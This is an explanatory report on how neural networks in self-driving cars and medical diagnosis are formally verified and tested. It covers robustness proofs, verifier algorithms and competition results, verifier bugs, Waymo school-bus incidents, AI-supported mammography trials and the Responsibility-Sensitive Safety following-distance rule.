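# Formal verification and testing of neural networks in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis

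## What does it mean to prove or to test that a neural network is safe?

Neural networks are computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of written instructions. Self-driving cars use them to interpret camera images, and clinics use them to look for cancer in mammograms and diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Mistakes in either setting can injure or kill people, so manufacturers and regulators want evidence that a system is safe before it goes into use and while it is in use.

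Evidence that a neural network is safe comes in two main kinds. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a network or system has a stated property for every input in a defined set. *Systematic testing* means running a system on inputs chosen by a stated method and checking the results, which shows its behaviour on those inputs only. A proof needs a *specification*, a requirement written precisely enough for a machine to check. A tester can often use less than that, such as an expert's label for each image.

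### A function made of sums

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. Layers of simple units compute the second list from the first. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples, without a programmer deciding what any single weight is for.

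Even a very small network can be hard to read. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, sets out two networks with the same structure: two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first has weights of 1, −1 and 0, and a little algebra shows that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The second computes

y = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

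and its purpose is much less clear. Bollig tries three inputs. The pair (3, 2) gives 3.049, (4, 9) gives 9.026 and (4, 93) gives 92.79, so it looks like a slightly inaccurate version of the first network.

Suppose an engineer's specification requires the output to stay within 0.25 of the larger input whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 100. All three trials satisfy it, but the network violates it at (100, 0), where the output is 107.9. If both inputs lie between 1 and 10, the first two ReLU units are always on, and the third is on only when x₁ is the larger. The network then reduces to two linear formulas, and a few lines of algebra prove that the output is always within 0.07 of the larger input. This proof covers infinitely many points, but not (100, 0), which lies outside the smaller range.

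Verification of larger networks has the same form. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines a property as a precondition and a postcondition, where the output f(x) must satisfy the postcondition for every input x that satisfies the precondition. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, usually looks for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property. The search takes a lot of computation, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) presents testing as a way to reduce it by giving up the guarantee. Testers can therefore work with large modern networks that verifiers struggle to handle.

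### The trouble with writing it down

Correct behaviour can also be hard to define. To prove that an animal classifier recognises dogs, someone would first have to define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a dog. Bollig points out that anyone who could do that would probably not need a neural network.

Researchers have therefore concentrated on properties that they can write down. The most studied is *local robustness*, which means that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given input. It matters because a tiny change to an input can change a network's answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard camera image in which turning one pixel green changes the answer from a red traffic light to a green one, though they concede that the example is arguably artificial. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues argue in *Neural Network Verification is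 a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that more examples alone will not ensure local robustness, because the property concerns inputs that are not in the data set.

Local robustness is proved only around particular images, and somebody has to choose them. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that in most cases no precise mathematical definition exists of the inputs a network will receive in operation, so specifications usually use small regions around known examples instead. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) reports encountering this problem in practice and concludes that its kind of proof gives no real guarantee for unseen data. A robustness proof therefore covers every input in the region around each chosen image, but the chosen images are still a sample, as they are in a test.

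### Network, system, outcome

A claim that a product is safe may be about the network alone, for instance that it labels 95% of a set of images correctly. It may be about the whole system, which includes the sensors, the rest of the software and any humans who work with it. Or it may be about outcomes in the world, such as crashes, injuries, missed cancers and deaths. Each kind of claim needs its own evidence. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, warn that analysing a learned component by itself may miss risks that come from its interaction with the rest of the system. They consider it an open research question whether, and how, a guarantee about a component can extend to the whole system.

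An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how a system can be safe at one level but not at another. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that on the morning of 12 January 2026 a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. An empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. There was no crash.

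That morning, the car stopped before any human driver did and sent the right question, but a person within the system gave the wrong answer. A claim that the car's software notices stopped school buses would therefore have held, even though the claim that the system obeys the law on school buses was false. The outcome was harmless, but a correct proof about the network that detects buses would not have prevented the violation.

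Interactions within the software can have the same effect. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then moved off too early. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). An existing feature, which had not caused this behaviour before, kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed the waiting car as an obstruction to the bus and moved it on.

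Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin incident. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Radiologists have a finer scale for the same distinction. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, sort studies into six levels. The lowest two cover technical feasibility and the accuracy of the software on its own. The upper four cover, in ascending order, the effects on a radiologist's diagnosis, on treatment, on the patient's health and on society. Of 173 products certified for sale in Europe by March 2023, 31% had published evidence at one or more of these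 upper four levels, and 34% had no peer-reviewed evidence.

### A car and a scan

A car acts in a *closed loop*, meaning that each action changes what its sensors pick up next. If it brakes late, the obstacle is closer in the next camera image and the software has less time to recover. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but still struck a child, who reported minor injuries. At that speed a car covers nearly four metres in half a second, which is too little time for a remote assistant to help. The assistant in Austin could take part only because the car had already stopped.

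Dangerous events are also rare per mile. When NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Waymo later linked 12 traffic citations received over roughly seven weeks to the early-departure fault, or about one per million miles. Citations surely undercount such events, but even if the events were several times as common, a small test fleet would have trouble finding them.

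Limiting the conditions in which a car drives leaves fewer situations to prove safe or to test. The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a manufacturer intends an automated vehicle to operate. Waymo's cars drive with nobody ready to take over, but only within such limits, which the company can tighten. According to NHTSA, Waymo had added weather restrictions by April 2026, after it emerged that the cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo also restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways, according to a second NHTSA recall notice. Both restrictions were interim measures while Waymo worked on the software.

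A diagnostic system usually gives one answer per patient, and often a clinician reads it before anyone acts on it. In a Thai screening programme described in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, retina specialists checked every image after the network as a safety measure. In medicine there is time for such checks, but reliable information about whether the network's answer was right is scarce.

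Two measures of accuracy depend on that truth. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software assigned each examination to one or two readers and helped them detect cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

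The researchers could not calculate those sensitivities until they had counted the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This result showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20% margin the trial allowed, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity is well supported, but these figures do not establish whether it lets women live longer.

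Networks in both settings are vulnerable to *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a network was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. A new city, a new scanner or a different group of patients can cause it. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use an eye-screening network in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed them. They found that social and environmental conditions in the clinics affected both the network's performance and the nurses' work. A test on stored images would reveal such effects only if the images came from similar conditions.

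### Six requirements

The following requirements, three for cars and three for diagnosis, range from some that can be written as a formula to others that nobody knows how to write that way.

1. A car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Distance, speed and braking are all numbers, which makes the rule a good candidate for a specification. Aviation offers a precedent in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system whose engineers wrote nine properties for a network with five numerical inputs. One of them, Cordeiro and colleagues note, forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

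2. A car detects pedestrians. Here the dog problem returns. The object-detection task in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses a much-reduced network and images of 52 by 52 pixels, and even then it specifies only that the raw outputs stay stable under small changes. It does not specify that a person in the picture counts as a person.

3. A car stops for a school bus and stays stopped until the signals end. The rule takes one sentence in ordinary language. Compliance runs over time, however, and depends on detection, prediction, planning and sometimes a remote employee.

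4. A diagnostic network gives the same diagnosis when an image changes slightly. This is local robustness, already in mathematical form. A network that called every scan healthy would satisfy it perfectly.

5. A diagnostic system reaches a stated sensitivity. Sensitivity is a share of real patients with a disease, so no single image can satisfy or violate the requirement, and somebody has to find out who was ill.

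6. A diagnostic system performs equally well across patient groups. If this means that the network ignores a sensitive entry such as sex in a patient's record, a verifier can in principle vary that entry and check the answer. If it means equal sensitivity for women and men, or for patients of different ethnic backgrounds, it calls for enough confirmed cases in every group.

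## How does formal verification of a neural network work, and how far does it reach?

Verifying a neural network means determining whether any input in X, the set of inputs that satisfy the precondition, gives an output in Y, the set of unsafe outputs that violate the postcondition. If none does, the property is true. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, but a proof takes more work.

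### One property, three attempts

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁)

Let X be the set of inputs with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and suppose any output y below −0.1 is unsafe. A verifier then has to show that y is at least −0.1 for every input in X.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each quantity in turn. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −1 and 2, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 2. The second ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the difference y is at least 0 − 1 = −1. This bound is true but too weak to prove the property. It doesn't disprove the property either, because no input produces −1. That would require the first ReLU to be 0, which happens only if x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and the second to be 1, which happens only if x₁ = 1. These conditions cannot hold together. Interval arithmetic misses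 this because it treats the two ReLUs as independent, although both depend on x₁.

Linear relaxation keeps that dependence. It encloses the bent graph of each ReLU between straight lines. If the input z of a unit can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, u(z − l)/(u − l). For the unit ReLU(x₁) this gives ReLU(x₁) ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the graph, so

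y ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5x₁ − 0.5.

The bound now depends on the slope α. In *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) write out the rules of DeepPoly, a widely used method. Their version uses a slope of 0 for such a unit, which here gives −1 again, at x₁ = 1. A slope of 1 also gives −1, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0. With a slope of 0.5, the x₁ terms cancel, leaving y ≥ 0.5x₂ − 0.5, which is never below −0.5. No other slope does better, because at x₁ = x₂ = 0 the upper line allows ReLU(x₁) to be 0.5 when its real value is 0, so the bound there is −0.5 whatever the slope.

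We can close this gap by splitting X into two cases. If x₁ is zero or more, so is x₁ + x₂, so both units pass their inputs on unchanged and y = x₂, which is at least 0. If x₁ is zero or less, ReLU(x₁) is 0 and y equals the other ReLU, which is also at least 0. The two cases cover X, so y ≥ 0 everywhere. The first case needs the algebra that cancels x₁, because interval arithmetic still gives a lower bound of −1 when x₁ is between 0 and 1.

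Kwiatkowska and Zhang classify verifiers by soundness and completeness. A verifier is *sound* if whatever it declares proved is true, and *complete* if, given enough time, it either proves a property or finds a counterexample. All three methods above are sound, but interval arithmetic and linear relaxation are incomplete, and neither reached a verdict in this example. Incomplete methods need less computation, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that they handle large networks better. Splitting can make a verifier of ReLU networks complete, because once every unit has a fixed sign, the network is a linear formula, and standard algorithms solve linear problems exactly.

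### Why some networks defeat every verifier

A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. A good verifier rules out most of them in large groups, but theory gives reason to doubt that any verifier can always do so quickly.

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is *NP-complete*. This means a proposed counterexample is quick to check, and a fast general method for finding one would also solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical clauses with three terms each.

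The translation from a 3-SAT puzzle to a network gives each variable an input between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The clause "A or not B or C" fails only when A is false, B is true and C is false. For inputs of 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(b − a − c) equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of all such units, so y₁ ≥ 1 means that every clause holds. A second output, y₂, adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, and is zero only if each input is exactly 0 or 1. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and nobody has found a method for 3-SAT whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle, or proved that none exists.

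The theorem concerns the worst case, and the networks that engineers build may be much easier to verify. The same 2017 paper introduced Reluplex, a verifier that extends the simplex method for solving linear inequalities. Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail. Katz and colleagues tested it on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, 45 small networks with 300 ReLU units each.

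ACAS Xu has been a benchmark ever since. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition tests four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. In 2026, three tools solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds each, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The winning tool took about two seconds for many of the proofs. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since all three tools used graphics processors.

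### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Most of the leading tools combine linear relaxation with splitting, a method called *bound propagation with branch and bound*. It usually works as follows.

1. The tool searches for a counterexample by starting from points in X and repeatedly moving them in the direction that brings the output closest to Y.
2. If the search fails, the tool pushes linear bounds through the whole network, layer by layer. If the bounds exclude Y, the property is proved.
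3. Otherwise it picks a unit whose input could have either sign and splits the problem into two. Each half has tighter bounds, because one bent graph has become a straight line.
4. It drops every subproblem whose bounds exclude Y and splits the others again, until none remain, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

α,β-CROWN, which has won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, follows this plan. The α in its name stands for slopes like the one in the example, which the tool adjusts by gradient ascent to make the bound as tight as possible. The β stands for the extra terms that carry the effect of each split into the bounds. A graphics processor can handle many subproblems at once. For networks with only a few inputs, some tools split the input ranges instead of the units. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, does both, depending on the size of the problem.

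Memory also limits verification. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, by Duong, describes a method that breaks a large verification problem into a sequence of smaller ones. For each part of the network, the method makes an assumption about what the previous part can output, and it refines assumptions that turn out to be too loose. In a test on 140 properties of seven networks, it verified nearly seven times as many properties as leading verifiers did.

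### Guarantees from samples

If a network is too large for bound propagation, sampling can still support a mathematical guarantee, though a weaker one. *Randomized smoothing* changes the classifier itself. Instead of labelling an image directly, the system adds random noise to many copies of it, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard form of the guarantee in 2019. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance

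R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and distance is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies all receive the label under test. Then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 1.23. With 10,000 unanimous copies R would be about 1.60.

The formula for R is a theorem and covers every image within the radius, but p is estimated from a sample, so up to one certificate in a thousand could be wrong at this confidence level. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that certified its network and then ran it without the noise and the vote would have no guarantee. The vote takes thousands of runs of the network for each image.

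*Conformal* methods leave the network unchanged but do not guarantee a result for every input. In the small example above, a tester could draw 999 inputs at random from X and record the smallest y. If the next input comes from the same distribution, the chance that its y is lower is at most one in 1,000. The smallest recorded value would almost certainly be exactly 0. With very little work, the tester would have a better figure than linear relaxation gave, without knowing anything about the network's architecture.

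The figure means something different, however. If a network's output drops to −5 in a patch that takes up a millionth of X, a sample of 999 points would miss the patch 99.9% of the time. The conformal statement would still be correct, because the patch is well within the one-in-1,000 allowance, but a sound verifier could not prove the network safe. The statement also assumes that the next input comes from the distribution that the tester sampled, and distribution shift or a deliberate attacker can break that assumption.

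Conformal methods are most useful where proof is infeasible. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) add a conformal method to a verifier that otherwise computes sound bounds. They report that the computation the method needs depends on the network's running time and not on its structure, which lets them analyse networks that label every pixel of a lung X-ray. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes an earlier version of the method as offering "only probabilistic guarantees".

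### What thirteen tools could prove in 2026

The annual competition gives the best overall picture of what verifiers can do. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, up from eight in 2025, and the organisers ranked 13 tools. Each problem instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The regular track had 3,373 instances across 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Its results on six of the benchmarks show how much the outcome varies.

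| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
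| Photographs in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photographs at full size (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% does not estimate the chance that a verifier will succeed on a new network. Almost a third of the instances come from the sentence classifiers, which have only one hidden layer. The tool teams also voted on which benchmarks belonged in the regular track, and proposers chose instances to be neither too easy nor too hard. For the vision transformers, for example, they removed images for which a simple method found a proof or an attack found a counterexample.

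Whether verification succeeds also depends on the network's architecture, not just its size. The winner resolved all 18 instances on VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters, but left 77 of 200 instances unresolved on transformers about two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, contain more kinds of non-linear operation than a plain ReLU network, and each kind needs its own relaxation. The size of X also matters, and in the VGG16 properties it ranges from changes to a single pixel to changes across all 150,528 colour values.

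Verification can give much stronger results for networks with few inputs. In the cersyve benchmark, the inputs are the two to six numbers that describe the state of a controlled machine, such as its position and speed. X is the entire bounded range of states, so nobody has to choose example inputs. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. For image networks, X is still a small region around one picture.

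Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and propagates linear bounds but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but it suggests that most violations in these benchmarks are easy to find and that most of the computing effort goes into proving that no violation exists.

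Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, wrote much of it. Vibecheck solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results from it. So writing a competitive verifier no longer takes a specialist team years of work. Users may also come to rely on verifiers whose code no person wrote line by line, which makes it more important to check the answers independently.

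### The price of provability

Ordinary networks are hard to prove robust, partly because many of them aren't robust. Researchers therefore use *certified training*, in which the training algorithm penalises weak bounds as well as wrong answers. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way, penalising both errors on altered images that an attack finds and errors that interval arithmetic cannot rule out. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

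*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier has proved local robustness. Kaulen used two radii on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At a radius of 2/255, where each colour value may change by up to 2 of its 255 steps, one network had 83.54% standard accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy. At 8/255, a network of the same design had 57.19% standard accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy.

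Networks trained to be certifiable give up some standard accuracy, which is the share of unaltered images they classify correctly. Classifiers trained without that requirement can exceed 95%, but at the larger radius the certified network misclassifies more than four unaltered images in ten. Its certified accuracy, the share of images proven to be classified correctly under any alteration within that radius, is about one in three. A hospital or a car maker would be unlikely to accept that trade-off on a real task, although results on ten classes of small photographs do not transfer directly to scans or street scenes.

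Certified accuracy is also only a lower limit on true robustness, because some proofs run out of time. A wider version of the network at 2/255 had a higher standard accuracy, 85.37%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%. The verifier timed out on 14.33% of its images, compared with 6.58% for the narrower network. If both networks were robust on every image that timed out, the wider one would reach 74.61% and the narrower one 72.62%, so it is unknown which network is more robust. Across all six networks, the verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unresolved, and Kaulen argues that verification time is becoming a bottleneck for progress in certified training.

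### How a proof can mislead

Verifiers can themselves have bugs that produce incorrect results. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and gives 10 for a correct one, yet eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result in the regular track. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. These counts include cases in which a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample. Such cases make up at least part of Agate's total, since its developer traced its poor showing partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The published totals do not separate invalid counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time, from false proofs, which are more serious because they can put an unsafe network into use.

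False proofs are also harder to catch. When tools disagree, the organisers ask for a counterexample and run it through the network. If no tool finds one, a false proof earns full marks. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances and took first place, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool found a counterexample for any of the instances, and the true answers are unknown. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but its extra 77 proofs need independent support, because on another benchmark it was penalised on seven of the eight instances for which other tools found counterexamples.

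An experiment in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows how wrong a buggy verifier can be. The paper examines an existing certifier that relies on *Lipschitz bounds*, which limit how fast the difference between two output scores can change as the input moves. If the top score leads by 3 and the gap can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, no change smaller than 1.5 can alter the answer. The method takes little compute and is correct as long as the limits are correct.

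The certifier computed its limits by repeated multiplication, rescaling the result at every step. The code added a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, but with very small weights, that constant made the computed limit far too low. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust, but they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. They had altered the network on purpose to expose the bug, so this is not the certifier's normal error rate. However, a supplier could do the same to make a fragile network look robust.

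Arithmetic causes subtler errors. Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers store them with limited precision and round after each step. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of its terms. The network that a verifier proves safe may therefore differ slightly from the one that runs in the car or the clinic. Rounding can also make the verifier's own bounds wrong, unless it rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

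The competition's organisers met this problem when they checked counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted small violations of the constraints, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. For 2026 they required inputs to satisfy the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output reaches the unsafe set only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns full points, but no longer overturns another tool's proof. Some contradictory results remained on a cruise control benchmark of 50 instances, where α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one of the 50 instances must therefore have received both answers, and no tool was penalised.

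Finally, a correct proof may concern the wrong property. As mentioned in the previous section, a diagnostic network that calls every scan healthy is perfectly robust. The MetaRoom benchmark is a less extreme example. It tests a realistic concern, whether an indoor robot's image classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves, and the winner proved 93 of its 100 instances. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, much smaller than the movement caused by bumping into a table leg.

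Some researchers try to bring specifications closer to real hazards by placing a second network, a generator, in front of the one under test. The generator turns a few numbers into realistic changes to an image, such as slanting a handwritten digit, and X becomes a range of those numbers. Six tools solved all 72 instances of a benchmark built this way. The proofs cover changes that no pixel-by-pixel radius describes well, but only those the generator can produce, so they don't cover smudged digits if the generator never learned to draw them.

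### Checking the verifier

Researchers can look for bugs in verifiers by testing them on problems with known answers. Manino's benchmark SAT ReLU consists of 100 logic puzzles, half with a solution and half without, turned into networks by a translation like the one described above. Four tools solved all 100 correctly. SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, includes networks with deliberately planted counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN received its only penalty of the regular track, and NeuralSAT received eight. Such benchmarks can reveal that a tool is unsound, but passing them doesn't prove that it is sound, because they cover only the problems they include, just as a test of a neural network covers only the inputs tested.

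A verifier can also output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the small network at the start of this section, the proof would list the two cases, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≤ 0, with the inequality that settles each. Only the checker would then have to be correct, because it would reject any faulty proof caused by a bug in the search. The competition does not yet require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues call a requirement for them a longer-term goal. Proofs for hard instances can also be long, since they must cover every branch.

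A third approach is to prove that the verifier itself is correct. Singh and colleagues built ProveSound, which automatically checks the mathematical rules that a bound-propagation method applies to each type of layer. If the rules pass, they are sound for networks of any depth. However, ProveSound checks a compact description of the rules, not the large programs that people run, so it could miss a coding mistake like the one Tobler and colleagues exploited.

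Tobler and colleagues wrote a new Lipschitz certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that its code certifies an answer only if the answer is robust. On a digit classifier, 95.40% of the test images were both correctly classified and certified, 0.01 percentage points fewer than with the old certifier on the same network. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. For colour photographs from CIFAR-10, computing the bounds took 19 hours. The certifier found 46.12% of those test images robust, and 35.95% were both correctly classified and certified.

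Their certifier handles only ReLU networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, without the added constants that most networks use. It calculates with exact fractions, but its specification assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic, which no deployed network does. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) argue that the software implementing a network must be proven correct before it is used in a safety-critical system. They use general software verifiers, which can account for rounding and other low-level details of the code. So far, the tools that handle millions of parameters mostly verify an idealised network, and the certifier with the strongest proof of its own correctness works on small networks.

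## Which driving requirements can be proved?

Driving software usually works in stages. Perception turns camera images and other sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns that choice into steering, accelerating and braking. Engineers can write specifications for planning and control because both use quantities measured in metres and seconds, but they mostly can't for perception, because it starts from pixels.

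### A safe following distance

The usual starting point for planning is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS states five common-sense driving rules mathematically. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. The driver should also take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

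The rule for following another car starts from a worst case. The front car, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at a rate of up to a_max,brake. The rear car, at speed v_r, takes a response time ρ to react and may even accelerate at up to a_max,accel in the meantime. It then brakes at a rate of at least a_min,brake until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_max,accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_max,accel)² / (2·a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2·a_max,brake)

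or zero if this comes out negative. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration limit is 2 m/s², and the two braking rates are 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes, by which time it is moving at 21 m/s, and needs another 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The gap must therefore be at least 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving.

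The proof that this prevents rear-end crashes is an induction over time. As long as the gap is larger than d, the cars are not touching. When the gap shrinks to d, the rear car must respond as described and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula allows for the front car's hardest braking, so the cars cannot touch during that period. The same argument applies to every later dangerous period, so the guarantee holds for a trip of any length.

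The theorem covers only front cars that brake within the assumed limit and never roll backwards. If the front car in the example brakes at 9 m/s², the gap is 2.8 m too short, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at 4.7 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and want regulators to choose the limits. With no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car would have to allow for an instant stop. The required gap would then be 65.4 m, and they argue that traffic could not flow normally at such distances. An official limit would settle who is to blame when somebody brakes harder, but it wouldn't prevent the crash, and how often drivers exceed the limit has to be measured.

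Another objection is that a proof based on RSS shows only that the car will not cause a crash, while passengers also want to avoid crashes caused by others. The reply is that no software could guarantee this, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot stop them from driving into it. That is a good defence of RSS as a specification, but a car could still satisfy RSS and have a poor injury record.

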